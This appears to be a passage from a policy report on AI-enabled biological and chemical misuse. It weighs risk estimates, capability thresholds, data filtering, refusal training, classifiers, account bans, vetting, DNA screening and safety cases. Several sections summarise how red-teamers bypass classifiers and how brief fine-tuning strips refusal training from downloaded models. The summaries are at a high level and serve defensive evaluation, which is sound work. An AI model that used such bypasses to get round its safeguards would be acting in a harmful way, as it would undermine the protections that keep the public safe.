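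In aviation, US regulators require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can test aircraft parts thousands of times, but attacks are harder to predict because attackers look for the routes that defenders have neglected. Righetti recounts that risk analysts have long disagreed about whether such methods suit terrorism at all. Experts who used similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether they were right depends on whether the chlorine bombs that insurgents set off in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 count as such an attack.

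The critics mainly worry about false precision. A manager who reads "0.15%" may forget that the range runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, and may treat a model that scores 0.14% as safer than one that scores 0.16%. An estimate with several unknown inputs is also easy to manipulate. In the invented example, a developer in a hurry could choose defensible inputs and arrive at an estimate of less than one death a year.

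AI companies mostly avoid estimating likelihood by using capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards once a model can do something specific. Meta has three levels. A model is "high" if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of the company's threat scenarios. Meta may release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate". A model is "critical" if continuing to develop it could contribute in the same way, or if releasing it would enable an otherwise impossible attack and Meta cannot reduce the danger. The biological and chemical scenarios range from unskilled people obtaining known weapons to well-funded groups developing new ones. Anthropic similarly separates known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its "Critical" level covers those that could open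 new ones.

A developer can test for these abilities before release without knowing how many terrorists exist. No one yet has a reliable estimate of the probability of a disaster, but a developer can still add protections when it is unsure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections against CBRN misuse as a precaution, because its tests could no longer rule out the danger.

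But the thresholds leave out most of the steps that lead to a disaster, including how many people want to attack, how often they try and how well the police and hospitals respond. They usually apply to one model at a time, although an attacker can use several. Murray and colleagues add that a company cannot know how much its safeguards reduce risk if it never measures that risk. Two models on either side of a threshold may also be almost equally dangerous. Meta gives no figure for "substantially".

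The tests for these thresholds are also uncertain, because they rely on the same harmless substitutes as uplift studies. A capability threshold implies a judgement about likelihood, even if it is unstated. A company that sets its threshold at the point where a model can help beginners must believe that beginners are numerous or dangerous enough to matter.

It therefore makes sense to use the threshold to trigger safeguards and the estimate to check the threshold. If a model crosses the threshold, the safeguards should apply even when the estimated risk is low, because a low estimate may only reflect optimistic inputs. If a model stays below the threshold but the upper end of the estimate is high, the assessor should find out which input makes it high and whether the threshold is in the wrong place. In the invented example, the assessor would first investigate the number of attempts, since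 no test of the model can measure it.

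## Choosing measures that limit uplift

Once assessors know which part of the estimate contributes most to the risk, they can look for a measure that lowers it. Developers can act before they release a model or while people are using it, and they can control who may use it. Governments and suppliers can control the materials that an attack needs. Most of these measures reduce an attacker's chance of success by limiting the model's help. Some also reduce the number of attempts, but hardly any affect how many people want to attack.

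### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a vast collection of text. If developers remove documents about a dangerous subject beforehand, the model has little information about it to repeat or piece together.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They filtered the training data to remove biology that serves as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

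When the models had to judge each possible answer on its own, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the removed subject. They did not do measurably worse in other subjects, including school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their tests of harmless knowledge because it overlapped too much with what they had removed, so we don't know how filtering affects the models' usefulness to virologists.

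Dropping whole documents also wastes harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead, which can cut one passage from a textbook and keep the rest. The study used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Its largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the compute.

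The factor of 7,000 measures computing, not how much less helpful the model became. In more practical tests, the filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, and their free-form answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as those of unfiltered models. Filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging, although all the models were tiny compared with the leading ones.

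Filtering works less well for models that specialise in biology. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better. The filtered models gained only about 36% of this improvement for viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%), but almost all of it for other proteins.

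Filtering fails when the model gets the missing facts from somewhere else. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers, the models could answer well. Many current systems can find such passages by searching the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a system adds little uplift, since the user could have done the search. That is less true of a beginner than of an expert, because finding the right source may be much of what a model contributes, as the Scale AI study suggested. Filtering also cannot guarantee that a capable model won't work out new dangerous information from harmless facts.

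### Training a model to refuse

After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of dangerous requests and reward it for declining them. This makes the model give out dangerous information less often, which lowers the elicitation probability but doesn't remove the capability.

The best evidence that retraining a model reduces uplift is Amazon's repeat of its radiological test. But Amazon had also changed its content filters, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the retraining.

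This measure hinders legitimate users when a model refuses a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Its most common failure is that a refusal is only probable, so a model may answer a request it has refused before, as Angell and colleagues showed through repeated sampling.

Data filtering can make refusal training more effective. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data filtered by token learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained on unfiltered data. This is evidence against the concern that a model that knows nothing about a subject would have trouble recognising which questions to refuse.

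### Withholding a model or releasing it in stages

A developer can also withhold a model, or some of its abilities, from the public. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not make protein design and some other biology abilities of its most capable model generally available. Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted their findings about weaknesses in cryptography.

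While the model is withheld, outsiders get no help from it, so no other measure has a larger effect. Withholding also sacrifices the most benefits. In the week that Anthropic described those limits, it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Scientists without access cannot do such work with the same model.

Withholding a model limits uplift only until another developer releases something similar. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that downloadable models lag closed ones by six to twelve months, so withholding is worth its drawbacks only if somebody uses that time. One way to use it is staged release, which gives defenders the model first. This works better for software than for biology, where the extra months help only if governments use them for something specific, such as improving the screening of DNA orders.

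### Classifiers on requests and answers

A provider can use a separate program to monitor a deployed model's traffic and stop dangerous answers. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers because a written "constitution" lists allowed and prohibited kinds of content. The company uses this list to generate many artificial examples and trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier reads the request and another reads the answer as the model writes it.

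In Anthropic's automated test of 10,000 attack prompts, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers added about 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which was too much for comfortable everyday use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A linear probe, which is a detector that needs very little compute, monitors the model's internal signals during every conversation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. Whether the reply continues depends on both scores. The table compares this system with a rebuilt version of the old one and with two intermediate designs. A "serious weakness" means a single approach that obtained answers to at least six of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's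 answer.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The new system's clearest gain is that it needs less computation. If the old system still added 23%, the new one would add less than 1%. The new design accounts for less of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to, because the rebuilt old system already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

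The final system probably protects better than the old one, but this is not certain. Testers found one serious weakness in it over about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They found no approach that worked on all eight questions.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means that one request in 2,000 is refused. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous, at least 49 of every 50 refusals go to people with legitimate questions. Chemists and biologists probably get most of these refusals, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

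Determined testers have bypassed some version of nearly every deployed safeguard. Classifiers can also fail when no one is attacking them. They check for a set list of subjects, so they may miss a new danger, and a classifier that processes one conversation at a time cannot detect a project spread over many.

### Monitoring and banning accounts

Account monitoring can partly fill that last gap, because a provider can examine everything one user has asked over several weeks. Monitoring mainly reduces the number of attempts, while classifiers reduce the chance that each attempt works, so the two are more useful together.

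Suppose a classifier lets through 4.4% of attempts, and each blocked attempt has a one in ten chance of getting the user banned. Someone who keeps trying has about a 32% chance of succeeding before being banned. If the classifier lets through only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 1%. Without bans, a persistent user would eventually succeed in both cases.

The best evidence for monitoring is Anthropic's September report on the misuse it had stopped, but outsiders cannot tell what share of misuse the company missed. A banned user may also open another account or switch providers, and some businesses have contracts under which the provider keeps little or no record of their conversations.

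Monitoring reduces users' privacy, and a mistaken ban can interrupt a scientist's work for weeks. Providers therefore need a quick appeal process and a high standard of evidence for anything more serious than a ban. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) calls for better ways to report signs of misuse to the police, which it describes as increasingly important alongside refusals and access controls. Reporting seems right when the threat is clear, because a banned user can continue elsewhere, but it would frighten someone who had only worded a homework question badly.

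### Vetted users and protected weights

Strict safeguards are easier to justify if people with a good reason can get an exemption. Under a vetted-user programme, a provider checks a person's identity, institution and purpose, then relaxes some restrictions. OpenAI announced one for life-science research with GPT-5 in August 2025 and a similar one for cybersecurity in February 2026. Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. Google opened its AI co-scientist to research organisations through a "trusted tester" programme. It also lets academics apply for the weights of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, although commercial interests probably play a part there too.

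Vetting reduces uplift only indirectly, by making the other measures less burdensome so that a provider can apply stricter ones to everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. Maiwald and colleagues mention a training method that confines sensitive knowledge to a removable part of the model, so the developer can give the full version to trusted users and the reduced one to the public.

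These programmes fail when their vetting fails, which can happen if an applicant's military link doesn't appear in the application, as in the chikungunya case. Vetting also favours people at well-known institutions. An independent researcher, or one at a small university in a poor country, may have an equally good purpose but more trouble proving it. Nobody has yet published a good estimate of how many legitimate users such programmes turn away.

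All the measures that a provider runs depend on preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers or monitoring. In 2024 RAND defined five levels of security for weights, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. When Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Such controls burden the developer's staff but hardly affect users. Their effect is very hard to measure because a successful theft might never be discovered.

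### When anyone can download the weights

Many developers publish their models' weights on purpose. When someone runs a downloaded copy, their requests do not pass through the developer's classifiers, and the developer has no account to ban and cannot recall the copy. The copy keeps its refusal training, but O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo this kind of safeguard. Of the measures discussed so far, only data filtering and the decision not to publish still offer much protection.

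Protection from filtering lasts longer because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover and must learn the subject from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this much training costs less than $100 in computing, and they restored the lost skill of their largest protein model for less than $80.

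Getting the right data may be harder. The biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000, and real weapons data should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. The data filtered out of protein models' training sets are mostly in public databases, so filtering protects these models much less. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their developers may also need to control access to the models or to the sensitive data.

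Developers of open models reply that outside researchers need weights to study safety properly. This is largely true. *Deep Ignorance* itself comes with published models for others to test, and Angell and colleagues could estimate rare harmful answers only because they had open models to alter. They also argue that openness helps defenders, since a hospital or a security team can run a model on confidential data without sending the data to another company, and that it keeps a few firms from controlling an important technology.

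The familiar argument that an equally capable model is already available does not help the first developer to publish a more capable one.

The benefits of openness justify publishing most models. The case for publication is weaker for a model that gives substantial uplift towards a catastrophe, because publication cannot be undone and safety researchers could study the model under a vetting programme instead. Vetting does less to address concerns about concentrated power, since the developer still decides who gets access.

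An assessor should judge an open model as if its refusal training were already gone. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that they did not reach its "High" level. The assessor also has to consider future tools, because people will still be using copies of the model when there are better tools for building on them.

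### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A person with perfect instructions for making a virus still needs its genetic material, and laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from a supplier. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. Screening lowers an attacker's chance of success whichever AI model the instructions came from, including a downloaded one.

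The United States has just made screening compulsory for part of the market. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy for it. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must do the following:

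- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified
- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new ones must run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

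It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress would apply more widely: H.R. 10197 in the House and the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. Congress had passed neither when NTI wrote on 12 November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a single bill that covers every supplier.

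*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports several American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT wanted suppliers to screen all customers and considered the 50-nucleotide minimum a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the many synthesisers already in laboratories are exempt, and that people can alter organisms without ordering DNA.

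The DNA synthesis industry mostly supports a law requiring screening. Gammack, who heads a company that sells synthetic DNA, explains why in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it can win business from those that don't. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also asked Congress in a letter to make screening compulsory. Their support is welcome, though DNA suppliers, not AI companies, would bear the cost.

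No one has measured how many attacks screening prevents. The most useful figures are targets for 2030 set by Monrad and colleagues, who fund work on DNA security. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% of suppliers to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being detected. An attacker who could tell which suppliers don't screen would avoid this risk, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep those suppliers hard to identify. They acknowledge that advances in DNA assembly and AI agents have already made some current methods inadequate.

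An American rule also cannot bind suppliers elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and argues that talks between the two governments should include screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins thinks that foreign suppliers may screen even without a treaty, for access to the American market.

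### RAND's layered strategy and preparation for an outbreak

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy that combines nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. The measures are meant to control access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse early and deter people from trying. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told RAND (2026) in a podcast that an attacker could get past any one layer of defense, so the strategy relies on several to make an attack harder from start to finish.

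Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same request, whereas a classifier and a DNA supplier look at different things. Cunningham and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale. Their probe improved a classifier more than a second classifier did, because the probe made different mistakes.

RAND designed the strategy for events at least ten times as severe as COVID-19, or roughly 70 million deaths. This is far above most thresholds in laws and company frameworks. Many of the measures would also hinder smaller biological attacks, but an assessor who uses SB 53's threshold of 50 people also needs measures against chemical weapons, which the strategy does not address.

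Some measures considerably hinder open science. Biologists share most of their data freely, and Guerra told Axios that she would limit the most dangerous datasets to legitimate scientists through tiers of access. The proposal is sensible if the restricted tier stays small, because a broad one would slow the research that produces vaccines.

Outbreak preparation is the only measure here that mainly reduces deaths per successful attack. RAND also counts it as deterrence, since an attack that is likely to fail is less attractive. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes new wastewater monitoring, about £1 billion for pandemic preparedness and a "Biothreats Radar" with real-time data on biological incidents. Such spending is easy to defend because it also helps against natural epidemics, and it works even if nobody knows which model an attacker used.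 It would do little against a toxin that kills within hours.

### Measures against false information and manipulation

Blocking a subject does little to prevent falsehood or manipulation, because both can occur in any subject. A false story about an election uses the same words as a true one, so a provider that blocked discussion of elections would block journalists and voters as well as propagandists. A lonely user can become emotionally dependent on a model through conversations about everyday subjects such as the weather.

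Data filtering is also a poor fit. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. They cite experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made a model easier to push into bad behaviour, perhaps because it had not learned to recognise that behaviour.

The more promising measures against false information limit its volume or help reveal its origin. A provider can limit how much text each customer generates, look for groups of accounts that push the same story, and mark its output so that others can identify it. Google, for example, puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in its generated images and text. Volume limits hardly affect ordinary users but can annoy legitimate publishers. Watermarks hardly inconvenience anyone, but they help only if platforms check for them, and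 they cannot show whether a statement is true. Training a model for accuracy reduces unintentional errors but does not stop someone who deliberately asks for false text.

To limit manipulation and dependence, developers have to change how the model behaves over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsuitable replies in conversations about mental health by 65% to 80%. The figure is based on replies, so it does not show how many users were better off. Companies can also suggest breaks, direct people to human help and stop rewarding models for keeping users talking. The last may be the most effective, but companies will probably be most reluctant to adopt it because they often want users to spend more time in the product.

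Halving the output of a network of fake accounts would probably do far more good than refusing any single false paragraph.

### Who can apply each measure

A measure is useful only to someone who can apply it. A downstream deployer, meaning a business that builds a product on another company's model, cannot filter the training data or secure the weights, and it usually sees only its own customers' conversations.

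| Party | What it can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Filter data, train refusals, decide on release, protect weights | Reports of real misuse |
| Company that hosts the model | Run classifiers, monitor and ban accounts, vet users | Test results that show what the model can do |
| Downstream deployer | Choose a suitable model, restrict its tasks and tools, report misuse | The developer's training and the host's filters |
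| DNA supplier | Screen orders and customers | An up-to-date list of dangerous sequences, and rules that bind competitors |
| Government | Set legal duties, test screening, prepare for outbreaks | Access to models and information from companies |

The deployer's measures have a modest effect but can have very little downside. A garden centre can limit its assistant to questions about plants, with no loss to customers and little left for an attacker to use. The deployer of a general research assistant cannot restrict topics in this way, because users value it for answering questions about almost anything.

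If the garden centre downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, it also becomes the host and is responsible for running classifiers and watching for misuse, because no one else will. Many small businesses could not do this well, so the developer should at least publish suitable filters with the weights, and the business should check that the filters are switched on.

The 2024 ISO outline divides responsibility for malicious use among several parties, so the assessment has to name the organisation that runs each measure and a person there who checks that it still works. Otherwise the deployer and the host may each assume that the other is monitoring conversations, and both may list monitoring as a safeguard when neither does it.

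## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk remains after a developer's safeguards are in place, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. That person needs an estimate of the remaining harm and a rule for judging it, preferably a rule chosen before the estimate is made.

### What remains in the invented example

In the earlier likelihood example, a model adds 40 expected deaths a year. Suppose its safeguards deny help to 90% of would-be attackers, who then behave as though the model did not exist. The other 10% still get help, so the model still adds 4 expected deaths a year.

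The residual figure of 4 is as uncertain as the 40. If each of the three baseline inputs again has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three, the residual figure has a 90% chance of being between about 0.6 and 27, and its average is about 8. The real range would be wider, because this calculation treats the 90% reduction and the model's tripling of the risk as exact.

Now suppose that half of the attackers the first model refuses get equally good help from another company's unprotected model. Of every 100 attackers, 10 get help from the first model, 45 from the rival's and 45 from neither. That means 55% get help, so the added deaths come to 22.

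| Models available | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|
| First model only, no safeguards | 40 |
| First model only, with safeguards | 4 |
| Rival's model only, which half of attackers would use | 20 |
| Both, with safeguards on the first | 22 |
| Both, no safeguards on either | 40 |

Attackers helped by the first model cause 4 of the 22 deaths, and those helped by the rival's model cause the other 18. But withdrawing the first model would prevent only 2 deaths, because half of the attackers it helps would switch to the rival's. A developer that wants to look harmless will report 2 deaths rather than 4.

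That way of counting fails when every developer uses it. If two companies released equally helpful unprotected models, and every attacker could use either, withdrawing one would prevent no deaths. Each company could truthfully report that its model adds no deaths, even though the two together add 40. The developer should therefore answer for the 4 deaths. The rival should answer for the 18, unless the first model encouraged people to attempt an attack before it refused them. A government has to deal with all 22. The figure of 2 is still useful because it is the most deaths that better safeguards on the first model could prevent while the rival's model stays unprotected.

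### Rules for accepting a risk

Nuclear regulators often set a fixed limit on risk. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that US operators must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter. Murray and colleagues calculate that the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours equals one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

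A fixed limit treats all companies alike, and nobody can move it after seeing the results. But when the likelihood is uncertain by orders of magnitude, whether a model passes depends on which figure the assessor compares with the limit. If the limit were 10 deaths a year, the invented model would pass on its central estimate of 4 and its average of 8, but fail on the upper end of its range. There is roughly a one in five chance that the true figure is above 10. The limit should therefore apply to the average, which includes the rare large outcomes, and there should also be a maximum acceptable chance that the true figure exceeds the limit.

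Limiting the risk from each model also does not cap the total risk from all models. If all of the roughly 95 power reactors in the United States were exactly at the limit, the country could expect a damaged core about once a century. Thirty AI models at 10 deaths a year each would together add 300 deaths a year.

Britain's nuclear regulator relies more on the principle that risk must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This helps when nobody trusts the estimate of total risk, because the assessor only has to compare the benefit of one measure with its cost. Suppose a new safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the remaining risk, and that society will pay up to $10 million to prevent a death. If the central estimate of the remaining risk is 4 deaths a year, the safeguard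 prevents 2 of them at $5 million each, so the developer should adopt it. The safeguard would fail this test only if the remaining risk were below 2 deaths a year, and the chance of that is about one in four.

Under ALARP alone, a very dangerous model could pass because its developer has run out of practicable measures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive deals with this weakness by adding an upper limit. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, except in extraordinary circumstances.

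Another rule allows no significant increase over the baseline. Anthropic recommends a version of it for the whole industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The rule depends on a ratio, which an assessor often knows better than the number of deaths. In the invented example, the safeguarded model raises the expected deaths from 20 to 24, an increase of 20%. If the baseline is wrong, the percentage stays the same but the number of additional deaths changes. With a baseline of 540 deaths, a 20% increase would mean 108 more deaths rather than 4.

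The word "significantly" also needs a numerical definition. A study too small to detect a doubling may find no statistically significant increase, as the Active Site laboratory trial did, and a developer could present that result as compliance. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests measuring against a fixed baseline, a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

Developers can avoid estimating likelihood altogether by matching a capability threshold with required safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* is unusually specific. Before Meta releases a model that could substantially contribute to a biological attack, the model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in the BioTIER test, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of attacking the model. A model that only just passed could still give unsafe answers to 60% of the requests under attack.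 If each try were independent, someone who tried three times would get at least one unsafe answer about 94% of the time. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them, but nobody can tell from either figure how many deaths it would allow.

None of these rules is good enough alone, but they suit different decisions. Once a capability threshold has triggered safeguards, a developer can use ALARP to decide whether to add another measure, and a fixed limit to decide whether to release the model at all. The increase over the baseline is worth reporting as a check on the other figures.

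It also matters who sets the limit. Behrens and Özcan found that governments commonly define the acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, and that companies have to prove they meet it. AI developers mostly set their own limits and decide for themselves whether they have met them. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a release, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement. Until governments set limits, a developer should at least publish its own limits before testing begins and have someone with no stake in the release check the result.

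### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the idea from a British military standard and describes two kinds that matter for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not give dangerous help even without safeguards. Once a model could give such help, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards are sufficient.

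Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary AI assistant. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a stated threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
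- The risk from that route stays below the threshold while the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Most of the work goes into the middle claim, where the developer turns test results into an estimate of harm.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get answers past the safeguards. The developer records how long each tester takes and grades every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer.
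3. Testers keep their accounts when they would have lost them, so that the test can continue, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account.
4. Experts estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work, both without AI and with the unprotected model. They also estimate how long attackers are willing to work.
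5. The developer adds the testers' extra time to the unprotected model's curve and calculates the expected harm.

Suppose an attacker with the unprotected model makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those requests. The attacker then has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

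If a is the number of attempts a year, D the harm from each success and f(t) the distribution of the time attackers will invest, the expected harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The model's uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model. (The paper's printed formula for the second term contains the curve for the unprotected model, but by its own definitions this should be the curve without AI.)

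The invented example shows how a figure such as 90% might arise. Suppose an attack requires the model's help with 60 requests, and an attacker using the unprotected model makes 2 a day and finishes in 30 days. Testers need another 75 days to get past the safeguards, and they would have lost their accounts three times, with each loss adding 5 days. With the safeguards, the attack therefore takes 120 days. If every attacker would work for 30 days but only one in ten would work for 120, and if partial help is worthless, the safeguards deny useful help to 90% of attackers.

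Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts stays fixed and that a model affects risk only by saving time. In the invented example, however, a third of the attempts happen only because the model is available. If attempts were fixed at 2 a year, the unprotected model would appear to add 20 deaths, and at 3 a year it would appear to add 30. Both figures understate the 40 deaths it adds in the example, so an assessor who uses this method should account for the extra attempts separately.

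Testing continues after release, because the public may find weaknesses that the testers missed. The imaginary developer promises to correct any problem within one month, before the risk passes the threshold. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a technique that defeats every safeguard suddenly appeared. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because an attacker still needs time to prepare. They call the one-month period arbitrary, and it would be far too long for an attack that someone could complete in a few days. They also acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few answers would be enough to cause great harm.

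The claim that novices are the only concern looks harder to defend than it did in 2025, because Anthropic's 2026 misuse cases involved working scientists. A developer would need a separate argument for skilled users, who need fewer answers from a model.

A long chain of claims also makes it difficult to be confident in the main claim because, as Murray and colleagues note, this requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. The example has eleven claims at its lowest level. If each had a 95% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all eleven were true would be only 57%. Being 95% sure of each claim is therefore clearly less reassuring than it sounds, although the claims are probably not independent and one false claim would not necessarily push the risk over the threshold.

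Much of the evidence in the example is expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The method is still worth using because critics can point to the specific claim that fails, which they often can't do when a system card calls the risk "low".

### When rivals release similar models

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed this since April 2025. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

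In the invented example, dropping the safeguards would not meet these conditions. The added deaths would rise from 22 to 40, because only half of the people refused would have found equal help from the rival. The argument that "they can get it elsewhere" holds only if nearly all of them can and do, so a developer that relies on such a clause should estimate what share would.

The choice of control group can have the same effect, even without such a clause. Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models, so its baseline rises each time a rival releases a strong model.

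Anthropic made the most disputed change of this kind. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on all developers, so if a careful company stopped while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive put it more bluntly in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company had also hoped that policies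 like its own would become industry standards or shape new laws, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes its admission that only some of this had happened.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders regard the change as a broken promise, and some conclude that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Critics also ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

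Anthropic's argument has some force against an open-ended pause, which could leave AI development to less careful companies. But every developer in a race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause because of competitive pressure, the situation in which the commitment was most valuable.

Some conditional commitments remain in the July version. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches them. Both commitments apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, so they would not cover a model that gave substantial help with a biological weapon but could do neither. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic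 promises to maintain or improve its current protections. It expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry but does not guarantee that it will.

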